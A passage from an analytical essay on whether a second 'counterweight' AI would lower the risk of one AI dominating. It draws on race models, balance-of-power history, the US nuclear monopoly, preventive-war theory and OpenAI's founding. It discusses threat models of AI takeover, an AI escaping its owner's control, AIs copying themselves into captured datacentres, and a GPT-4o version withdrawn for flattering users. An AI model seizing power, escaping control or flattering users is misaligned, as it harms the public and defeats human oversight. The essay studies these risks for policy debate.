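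The models also differ on how a serious but survivable AI accident would affect the race. According to *Strategic Preemption*, an accident wouldn't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, anything that makes governments more afraid of losing control brings a pause closer. They think this fear has been growing since 2023, citing opinion polls, open letters from scientists and new government safety institutes. But *Strategic Preemption* points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were raising the alarm.

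### More protection or more time

Armstrong's model and the one by Roussel and colleagues can both make a close rival look dangerous, but neither includes the protection that rival might give. Millidge argues that if a single dominant AI would probably be bad, a team should try to narrow the gap even if it can't win, because a smaller gap gives the winner less time to take over. Cotra objects to keeping several companies level, partly because a tighter race leaves less slack for work on alignment and control.

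A simple calculation shows when each consideration matters more. Let d be the chance that the leader comes to dominate, b the chance that this ends badly, and a the chance that a world without a dominant AI ends badly. The total risk is

d · b + (1 − d) · a.

Now let a closer rival reduce the chance of domination from d₁ to d₂, while the loss of safety time adds x to both a and b. The rival reduces the total risk only if

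(d₁ − d₂) · (b − a) > x.

For instance, a rival that cuts the lead from twelve months to three might lower the chance of domination from 80% to 30%, but the lost time might add 10 percentage points of risk. If domination ends badly 60% of the time and a divided world 30% of the time, the rival lowers the total risk from 54% to 49%. If a divided world instead ends badly 50% of the time, the rival raises the total risk from 58% to 63%.

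So a close rival is worth having only if a world divided between two AIs would be much safer than one dominated by a single AI. If the two AIs shared the same faults, or made a deal at people's expense, the divided world would be almost as bad, and people would have given up time for safety work for little benefit.

How much of the gap the rival can close also matters. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, when an attack takes four months to prepare and a defence takes one, the second AI survives only if it is less than three months behind. Cutting a twelve-month lead to six would give up half a year of safety work without protecting anyone. Cutting it to two months would give up more, but the second AI would survive. A half-hearted attempt to catch up could therefore be worse than either a serious one or none at all.

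How much lost time raises the risk depends on how much safety research people have already done. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that this research has diminishing returns, with the risk shrinking by the same proportion in each period. If the risk halves every six months, a developer that starts from nothing faces a 25% risk after twelve months of work and a 71% risk after only three. If the developer already has two years of work behind it, losing the same nine months raises the risk only from 1.6% to 4.4%. A close rival would therefore do much less harm once safety methods were mature, though real progress on them is unlikely to be this regular.

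### The case against racing

A lead in AI makes people safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead for alignment work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States would use its lead this way. They say the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment, and that an American monopoly could also give power to a dictator at home.

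Rendall and colleagues oppose a race by either side, even to create a Chinese counterweight. They warn that a rival may get ahead, the competition may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. Arms races have always carried the first two dangers. The third is new, and the winner would face it too. They expect a race to take time and money away from safety research and make it much harder for the two countries to work together on safety. They also expect it to encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder.

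They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. The two countries don't yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its powerful H200 chips. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in working towards superintelligence. One company's plan is not a national crash programme, but it shows how little outsiders can know for sure about China's aims.

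If China isn't racing yet, the world isn't yet in the situation *Strategic Preemption* describes, where the other side is certain to deploy. An American crash programme could help bring that situation about, and so could a Chinese one meant only as a counterweight. Rendall and colleagues would rather the countries shared safety research, so that whoever finishes first knows how to align its AI. This would reduce the harm from lost time without requiring either side to fall behind.

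Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also give reasons against it. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, other states have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if it escaped control. If the AI obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts and parliament.

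The risk of losing control is also highest in the scenario the racers describe, where the first owner of general AI gains a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or step in, so the first owner would be unlikely to gain that advantage. Gaining it would require extremely fast progress, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control.

A state could reduce the danger of attack by letting its opponent believe that the opponent might win the race. A strong rival AI would have this effect. But Katzke and Futerman point out that the race would then have to be so close that both sides put almost everything into building superintelligence, which would eliminate the safety margin that was supposed to justify getting ahead.

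They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone should get 2 and one that holds back alone should get 0, although the printed table swaps these two payoffs. With the intended payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than 11% likely to do the same.

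That low figure depends on how much more the states value joint restraint than winning alone. If a government rated a solo victory at 12, above the 10 for joint restraint, it would again face a prisoner's dilemma. Equal states in the model by Roussel and colleagues also face one when C is below 1.6. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational even though it could kill everyone. In it, the United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control and that China is 20% likely to build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because 10% is the lower risk. An agreement with inspections could reverse the decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

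### The case for a faster race

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the period before general AI exists is the most dangerous. States know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend. Progress in AI is hidden in code and data, so it can't be tracked by satellite the way missile silos can. Governments may then assume the worst and get into a crisis by mistake. Kreps argues that faster development would shorten this period, provided states could see roughly how far the others had got.

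Kreps also expects general AI to help governments understand one another. Before imposing a blockade, for example, leaders could use it to estimate how the other side would interpret the move and whether it would escalate. Rival countries could keep their own systems and agree on common tests and ways of presenting forecasts. If their forecasts were similar, each side would have a better idea of what the other expected to happen.

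This is a plausible account of how a war could start by accident, but it depends heavily on openness. Kreps assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results and the scale of training, but admits that a state hoping for an advantage may prefer to hide them. A race gives it more reason to do so. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that teams took more risks with safety when they knew where they stood in the race. The two views are compatible, because better information could prevent a war between states while making an accident with AI more likely.

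*Strategic Preemption* suggests that openness would do less to calm a race as a rival AI neared completion. If inspections showed that the rival was years from deployment, the leader could slow down and work on safety. If they showed that it was nearly ready, the side that was behind might rush out an unsafe AI before it lost everything.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the same collection, thinks speed itself is the problem. In 2025, leading companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas in 2023 they had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods could explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that companies should then have been fixing more known faults before release, and OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and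 Google DeepMind also had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

Kreps and Brundage also expected very different timetables. Kreps thought full general AI was 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, so hurrying could save little time. If each year of uncertainty carries a 2% risk of a major war, getting general AI ten years sooner avoids a risk of about 18%, while getting it one year sooner avoids only 2%. In both cases, faster development also leaves less time for safety research.

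Even if Kreps is right, the first general AI may not need a close rival. A single leader could shorten the period of uncertainty just as well by developing AI quickly and letting other governments follow its progress. A second project would add to the uncertainty unless it was equally open.

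## What the history of balances of power among states shows

Much of the thinking about counterweights comes from the study of how states have dealt with dangerous rivals. According to balance-of-power theory, states arm or form alliances against the strongest one, so none ends up ruling the rest. If that happened reliably, a rival to the first general AI would probably appear whether or not anyone argued for one.

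### Why states are supposed to balance

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them to protect them, so each has to see to its own survival. A state can't be sure that a much stronger neighbour will stay friendly, so it can look for allies or build up its own strength, often by copying the stronger state's weapons and institutions. A government that built a counterweight AI would be taking the second approach. Waltz expected other states to balance even against a well-meaning United States, and he called a world with one great power "the least durable of international configurations".

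Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several. When there are five, each has to guess who will side with whom, and may tie itself too closely to an ally or rely too much on others to fight. Germany followed Austria-Hungary into war in 1914 partly because it needed to keep its main ally. In the 1930s, the countries that Hitler threatened each hoped that somebody else would do the fighting. When there are only two great powers, each knows where the danger comes from and relies mostly on itself, so allies matter less. China's change of sides in 1949 hardly affected the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union.

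This would favour one well-matched rival over the several followers that Millidge prefers. But the argument rests largely on the Cold War, when both sides also had nuclear weapons, and Waltz came to credit those weapons with much of the peace. Worlds with three powers may be worse than worlds with two or with more than three. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three such systems, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century. When one power suddenly weakened, the other two had a strong incentive to race each other to prey on it. Similarly, if one of three AI developers had a serious accident, the other two might race to take its chips and models.

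### Whether one dominant power can last

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Waltz's theory implied that other states would soon balance against the United States. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that they wouldn't, because the American lead was so large that no likely alliance could match it, and states don't usually start contests they are sure to lose. No state was challenging the United States for first place either, which removed a common cause of great wars. Geography also discouraged balancing, because if China armed itself against the United States, its neighbours would feel threatened first.

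Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks later argued, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), that the constraints on a leading state weaken once its power passes a certain threshold. On this view, balancing has to happen early. If people started building a rival AI only after the first was clearly dominant, resistance would no longer be worthwhile.

Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that a world with one great power may last, but isn't peaceful. The United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Those years make up less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter of its time at war. He argues that this is because a small state in a dispute with the dominant power has no other great power to protect it. The small state can give in or try to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, but if it tries to arm, the dominant power may attack to stop it.

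During the Cold War, Cuba could turn to Moscow for protection against the United States. People who don't own the first general AI would want a rival to it for much the same reason. But this kind of protection also did harm, because the superpowers armed opposite sides in wars that killed millions of people in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere.

Political scientists disagree about whether the period of American dominance is over. Brooks and Wohlforth said in 2023 that it wasn't. A reply published by the Cato Institute accepted that the United States was still the strongest country but called unipolarity "an artifact of the past". If American dominance has ended, the main reason is China's economic growth rather than a coalition of worried states, and much of that growth came from trade with the United States and its allies.

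### How often balancing failed

Waltz believed that domination had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", but most of the evidence came from modern Europe. Wohlforth and eight other scholars looked elsewhere. They published their results in 2007 in an article, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, and at greater length in a book, *The Balance of Power in World History*, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth. These are the systems they studied and what became of each.

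| System | Strongest power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | It dominated the region until Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE | Persia | Greek cities drove back its invasion |
| Mediterranean, around 200 BCE | Rome | It went on to control the whole region |
| India, 600–232 BCE | Magadha | It built an empire over most of the subcontinent |
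| China, up to 221 BCE | Qin | It conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas | They dominated their regions until the Spanish conquest |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | It kept a lead that its neighbours mostly accepted |

The scholars counted a system as balanced if it had two or more great powers of comparable strength. They counted it as unbalanced once one state had political and military control over most of the others, even if it hadn't annexed them. They also examined what states did, because a system can end in an empire even if every state tried to stop it. An alliance counted as balancing only if it aimed to check the strongest state. An alliance with the strongest state against a local enemy counted as the opposite.

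Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They give several reasons. Stopping a would-be conqueror benefits every threatened state, but only those who fight suffer the losses, so each is tempted to wait for the others to act. It may also be unclear whom to stop, because several states usually have ambitions and a coalition against the strongest can help another to dominate. A state may reasonably side with a strong but distant power against a slightly weaker neighbour, and find that it has helped the distant power to win.

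A clever conqueror makes all this worse. Qin made separate deals with its rivals and bribed their ministers, so they seldom acted together for long. Its rivals could in principle have copied the reforms that made it strong, but such reforms tend to hurt powerful people inside a state, who resist them. Where a conqueror could govern new territory well, each victory made the next one easier.

Rebellions, which were more common among people with a strong local identity, slowed empires down. So did the new opponents that empires met as they expanded beyond their old frontiers. Power in modern Europe stayed balanced partly because Russia and then the United States joined in from its edges. The first general AI may face no such outsiders if every serious developer is already in the race.

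After reviewing four books, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva) that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version, in which states worry about relative power but don't reliably produce a balance, might still hold. It gives reason to expect that some governments will want a rival AI to check the first, but not that they will build one in time.

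### The American nuclear monopoly

Between August 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had by far the largest economy. This is the closest historical parallel to having the only general AI, and the United States didn't use its advantage to take over the world.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. A 1945 study by the US Army Air Forces, cited in Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, estimated that it would take at least 39 to destroy the Soviet war machine. The United States had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later, about 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in mid-1949. The number that planners wanted also grew. *The inception of the U.S.-led nuclear alliance system* describes a plan from Truman's presidency to drop 133 bombs on about seventy Soviet cities in thirty days. The United States didn't have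 that many until the last year or so of its monopoly.

Delivering the bombs was also a problem, because bombers couldn't reach Moscow from America and would have had to fly from Britain or somewhere closer. The B-36, which had a range of 10,000 miles, arrived in June 1948, but Sandboxx reports that it was unreliable and not fully operational until 1951. In May 1949, an American military committee judged that the attack on seventy cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but wouldn't force a surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. In terms of the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the lag was four years, and preparing a decisive attack took longer.

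American leaders were also reluctant to exploit their nuclear monopoly, though some people wanted them to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. According to an account in CrimeReads, when officials told President Truman in May 1948 about tests of more powerful bombs, he said there was now "enough to wipe out a good part of the world". He wished Stalin could see one explode, because he thought that would rule out another war.

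The American nuclear monopoly didn't even make the Soviet Union obedient. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as an act against the Soviet Union that upset the postwar balance. In August 1945 he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. In June 1948 he cut off the land routes to West Berlin, and Truman supplied the city by air for almost a year instead of using the bomb to force the routes open.

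The United States did offer to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Countries that cheated would face punishment that no great power could veto. The Americans would destroy their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first and discuss inspections later, and it refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the talks had effectively failed.

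Either order, inspection first or disarmament first, required one side to take a large risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its main advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb. A government that offered to hand over the only general AI would face a similar problem, because nobody else could be sure it hadn't kept a copy.

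In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. The bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki, and the Americans learned of the test when one of their aircraft picked up the fallout.

### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall, one of the people who helped the Soviet Union copy the atomic bomb, wanted to prevent an American monopoly before it began. He was a Harvard student when the Manhattan Project hired him at 18. In late 1944, at the Los Alamos laboratory, he wrote down the principle of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium to set off a nuclear explosion. His former roommate, Saville Sax, took the paper to a Soviet officer in New York. Two journalists who investigated the case concluded that Hall had revealed the principle before the better-known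 spies Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass.

More than fifty years later, Hall said in a statement that he had worried about what an American monopoly might lead to if there was a depression after the war (Los Angeles Times, *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*). He said he had planned only a brief contact, to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, but "it was not to be". The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* adds that by the summer of 1944, with the German army in retreat, Hall feared that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union. He was also a communist, as a 1997 book review in the Los Angeles Times points out, so fear of a monopoly may not have been his only reason.

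It is hard to say how much difference Hall made. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the same bomb in 1945, and historians often estimate that all the spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who leaked a general AI could save a rival far more time, because a stolen model would work as soon as the rival had enough chips to run it.

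The Soviet bomb was a weak counterweight at first. In June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could drop them on the Soviet Union, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. That same month, North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. Historians disagree about how far having the bomb had emboldened him. If it did, Hall's counterweight helped cause the Korean War, and it could not reliably deter a war until years later.

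The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a frightening lead doesn't have to end in domination. It is weaker evidence that a rival was needed to prevent it, since the United States held back for four years without one. But nobody knows how long that restraint would have lasted. The American stockpile grew more than twentyfold between 1947 and 1950, and a later president with thousands of bombs and no nuclear rival might have behaved differently. The United States was also a democracy that had just finished a long war, which may have made it more restrained than the owner of a general AI would be. And that owner could spend those four years using the AI to improve itself, which atomic bombs can't do.

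### Why a leader might attack a rival that is catching up

In the bargaining model of war, a leading state may attack a rival that is catching up because the rival can't commit to staying moderate once it is strong. Fearon set out this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Fearon's model shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ in any later year. The leader values each year at δ times the one before, and a war would cost it c. The most the rising state can offer is to give up everything this year, so the leader attacks if

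δ · p₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)² · c.

If δ is 0.9, everything in dispute, now and in future, is worth 10. Suppose a rival would have a 5% chance of winning a war today but will have a 50% chance once its counterweight AI is ready. The leader attacks if war would cost it less than 40, or four times everything in dispute. If the same rise took nine years, at five percentage points a year, the leader would attack at the outset only if war would cost it less than 4. If the rival already had a 45% chance and was rising to 50%, the leader wouldn't attack at all. Keeping a rival close from the start is therefore much less provocative than a crash programme that starts from far behind.

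The formula also shows why nuclear retaliation matters. With these figures, a leader that expected war to do it more than 90 in damage would never attack, however large the shift. But a government that thought its survival was at stake would value what it was protecting far more highly, so the same damage would count for less by comparison.

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. But the list is a selection of major rivalries, and it can't show that the power shift caused each war. Two of the four peaceful cases date from after 1945. The United States also did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during its own nuclear monopoly, because it expected the monopoly to last several more years, knew little about where the Soviet factories were,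 and feared that the Red Army would respond by invading Western Europe.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this reasoning to AI through three scenarios. They consider war unlikely in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on general AI than to prevent one. If they are right, a state building a second general AI as a counterweight would be in more danger of attack than the state that built the first.

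A later RAND paper on the same question found that the risk of war is highest if leaders believe general AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially one that comes quickly and lasts. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, infers from this in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that explaining to politicians how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to start a war over it. The case for a counterweight is especially prone to this problem because it depends on convincing a government that whoever has the only general AI may dominate everyone else.

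The RAND paper recommends spreading AI development over many well-protected datacentres, so that no single attack could stop it. This would help a rival AI project survive until it was finished, but it would also make the AI harder for its own side to shut down if it turned out to be misaligned.

Other analysts doubt that a preventive attack would work even now. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure enough of the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. However, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to become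 able to disarm it.

Mueller suggests three ways for a state to discourage an attack on its AI projects. It can protect them so well that an attack looks futile, threaten to retaliate, or offer the other side something for leaving them alone, such as shared technology. Threats are least useful against sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The builders of a counterweight could combine protection with an offer, for instance by letting the leader's inspectors see that the new AI was suited to defence, though this would mean showing a hostile government how it worked.

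### Where AIs differ from states

A government with a general AI still has borders, cities and an army, so this history is a reasonable guide to how it would treat a rival government. It is a poorer guide to AIs that act for themselves, because they could grow and fight in ways that states can't.

Conquest usually strengthened ancient empires slowly, because they had to govern the people they had defeated, who might rebel. An AI that seized a rival's datacentre could fill it with copies of itself the same day, with no defeated population there to rebel. Rendall and colleagues note that AIs that copy themselves could come to far outnumber people. But copying also helps those who are behind. Qin's rivals would have had to remake their armies and governments to catch up with it, whereas those behind in AI could steal the leader's model and run it unchanged. Whether copying favours domination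 or balance depends partly on whether it is easier to steal models or to capture the computers that run them.

States have also usually had time to correct their mistakes. Defeating revolutionary and Napoleonic France took seven coalitions and more than twenty years, and several of the early coalitions collapsed. If an AI could become dominant within weeks, its rivals might have time for only one attempt to stop it. AIs might form coalitions faster than governments do, but governments would still be slow to decide whether to let them.

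An AI's strength is also easier to hide. The CIA's forecast of the Soviet bomb was wrong by years, even though a nuclear programme needs mines, reactors and a test that leaves fallout. Rendall and colleagues point out that AIs are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that one side might go to war without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says American security probably won't be good enough to stop China from following technical progress inside American AI projects. But even if a spy stole a model's code and test results, nobody might be able to tell from them what the model would do in a war. Inspectors would have nothing as easy to recognise as the uranium mines in the Baruch Plan, because military and civilian AI can be almost identical.

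Finally, distance protects states. Armies get weaker as they move away from home, and the Aegean Sea helped the Greek cities hold off Persia. A cyberattack doesn't weaken with distance, so a weaker AI can't count on distance to protect it or retreat into its own interior to gain time. An AI has no territory, but the datacentres, power stations and chip factories it depends on all stand on some state's territory. Until AIs can defend those sites themselves, a government with troops nearby can still cut off the power, whether or not a second AI exists.

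## What the AI industry shows about leads, rivals and defence

Governments can cut the power to a datacentre, but private companies build nearly all the advanced AI that runs there. The founders of one such company, OpenAI, started it as a counterweight to Google, which they feared would build the first general AI. The founders later fell out, and a lawsuit made many of their emails public.

### OpenAI's founding

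In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that wanted to build general AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could realistically stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of court exhibits posted on the forum LessWrong.

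A month later, Altman proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which seemed to him the safest kind of future. But a foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it when the proper use wasn't obvious. Altman also wanted to beat Google, whereas a counterweight only has to arrive soon enough afterwards. If the plan had succeeded, there would still have been a single leading AI, owned by the foundation instead of Google.

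Musk was worried about DeepMind in particular. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* also reports his fear that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but that phrase comes from a 2017 letter to Musk by two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They were describing his fear and said they shared it.

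The new laboratory had far fewer resources than Google. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI team, had about 100,000 chips for training AI, compared with OpenAI's 600. Sutskever thought general AI might need up to $10 billion of hardware, and OpenAI was a charity. According to another OpenAI (2024) post about the dispute, it received less than $45 million in total from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

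The founders agreed that they needed a company that could take investors' money, but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own most of the shares and control the board at first. He expected his influence to shrink to about a quarter as the board grew. Brockman and Sutskever doubted that he would give up control. They wrote to him in September 2017 that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it should not adopt a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them that they could always leave. They answered that once the company was close to general AI, the company would matter more than any individual in it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding them.

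In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google". He soon suggested attaching it to his car company, Tesla. He called this the only path with any hope, but thought that even with Tesla the chance of being "a counterweight to Google" was small. He left OpenAI in February. That December he put its chance of being relevant to Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its resources and way of working changed dramatically.

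OpenAI's resources did change dramatically after it set up a company with capped profits for investors in 2019. Microsoft invested a billion dollars that year and much more later. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Google was trying to match it. So OpenAI had caught up in about five years, having started with 0.6% of Google Brain's chips.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a counterweight, but Google made it easy. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Google also supplied OpenAI's computing until Altman arranged a move to Microsoft at the end of 2018. A company or an AI trying to dominate would presumably not publish such research or supply a rival's computing.

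### Rivals to the rival

OpenAI soon had counterweights of its own, founded by people who did not think the existing competitors were enough to keep AI safe. Several of its senior researchers left over disagreements about safety and other matters, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful models. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

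Rivals can also disappear through mergers. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, the company discussed merging with Anthropic. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* notes that the trial confirmed these talks. A merger would have combined two of the leading developers within days, more because of a boardroom crisis than because of the balance of power.

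Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission by taking billions of dollars from Microsoft and creating a profit-making company. In May 2026 the jury decided unanimously that he had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. But the emails show why a counterweight is hard to keep independent. OpenAI needed billions of dollars to be strong enough, and the people who could provide the money wanted power or profit in return.

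### Whether OpenAI prevented dominance or sped up the race

Google does not dominate AI today, and OpenAI probably deserves some of the credit. The four leading AI companies in early 2026 were Google, OpenAI, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, and a company founded by OpenAI's largest early donor. Without OpenAI, Google might have faced no American competitor of similar strength, except perhaps Meta.

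OpenAI, which was meant to be a counterweight to Google, also seems to have made Google move faster. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT, but hadn't offered it to the general public. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Google launched a competing chatbot and merged Google Brain with DeepMind. One commenter on the email archive argues that Musk's fear of Google ended up "dramatically heating up the race for AGI", in which DeepMind had faced no real competition before.

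The founders had wanted to avoid this. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI wouldn't destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race", and in its charter that April OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to general AI first. It has never used that clause, and any developer can argue that its competitors aren't careful enough to qualify.

How much good and harm OpenAI did depends on how fast Google would have moved alone. It is hard to believe both that OpenAI greatly sped up the race and that it saved the world from imminent domination by Google. If Google would have taken ten years longer, OpenAI left the world ten fewer years to prepare, and the monopoly it prevented was still far off. The monopoly was close only if Google would have moved almost as fast, in which case OpenAI sped up the race very little.

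Nobody can settle this, because we can't observe what would have happened without OpenAI. Other companies might have used Google's published research to do the same thing a year or two later. Google might also have used a monopoly cautiously, or not at all. The case shows that a rival can catch up with a leader that isn't trying to stop it, but it doesn't show what the leader would have done without a rival.

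### How far apart the developers are now

On the Arena website, people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best ratings in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI, followed by 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek, both Chinese. In this system, a model rated d points above another should win a share of the votes equal to

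1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Anthropic's model should therefore beat OpenAI's 53% of the time and DeepSeek's 61% of the time.

Most voters ask everyday questions, though, so these ratings may not show differences in harder work such as hacking or AI research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score. In its data for May 2026, OpenAI led with 159.4. Google had been ahead in February, but OpenAI overtook it after two weeks. For each of five other developers, the table gives the best generally available model and an earlier model that had scored at least as high.

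| Developer | Model | Score | Earlier model with at least that score | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months |
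| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 8 months |

All these developers have released stronger models since. The exact number of months means little, because the uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide, and a score just 0.2 points lower would have put Alibaba eight months behind instead of five. Still, the broad pattern fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

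The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, is similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

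Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, appeared to narrow the gap with the leading US models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counts 19 wins for K3 over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on 35 tests that Moonshot itself chose.

These figures put several developers only months apart, so anyone who built a general AI today would soon face a potential counterweight. But the figures compare products that customers can use, while domination would depend on the strongest system inside each company. Anthropic had already shown a stronger model than Opus 4.7 to a few chosen organisations in April. If one developer keeps its best system for itself and another sells its best at once, their public products may look level even when the two companies are half a year apart.

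Money and chips are also much less evenly spread than test scores. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China had 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. China's six leading firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a sum that Sutskever thought in 2017 might buy all the hardware for a general AI. A new laboratory could hardly rise on charitable donations as OpenAI did, so any future counterweight will probably have to come from an existing developer or a rich government.

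### Whether AI research is widening the gaps

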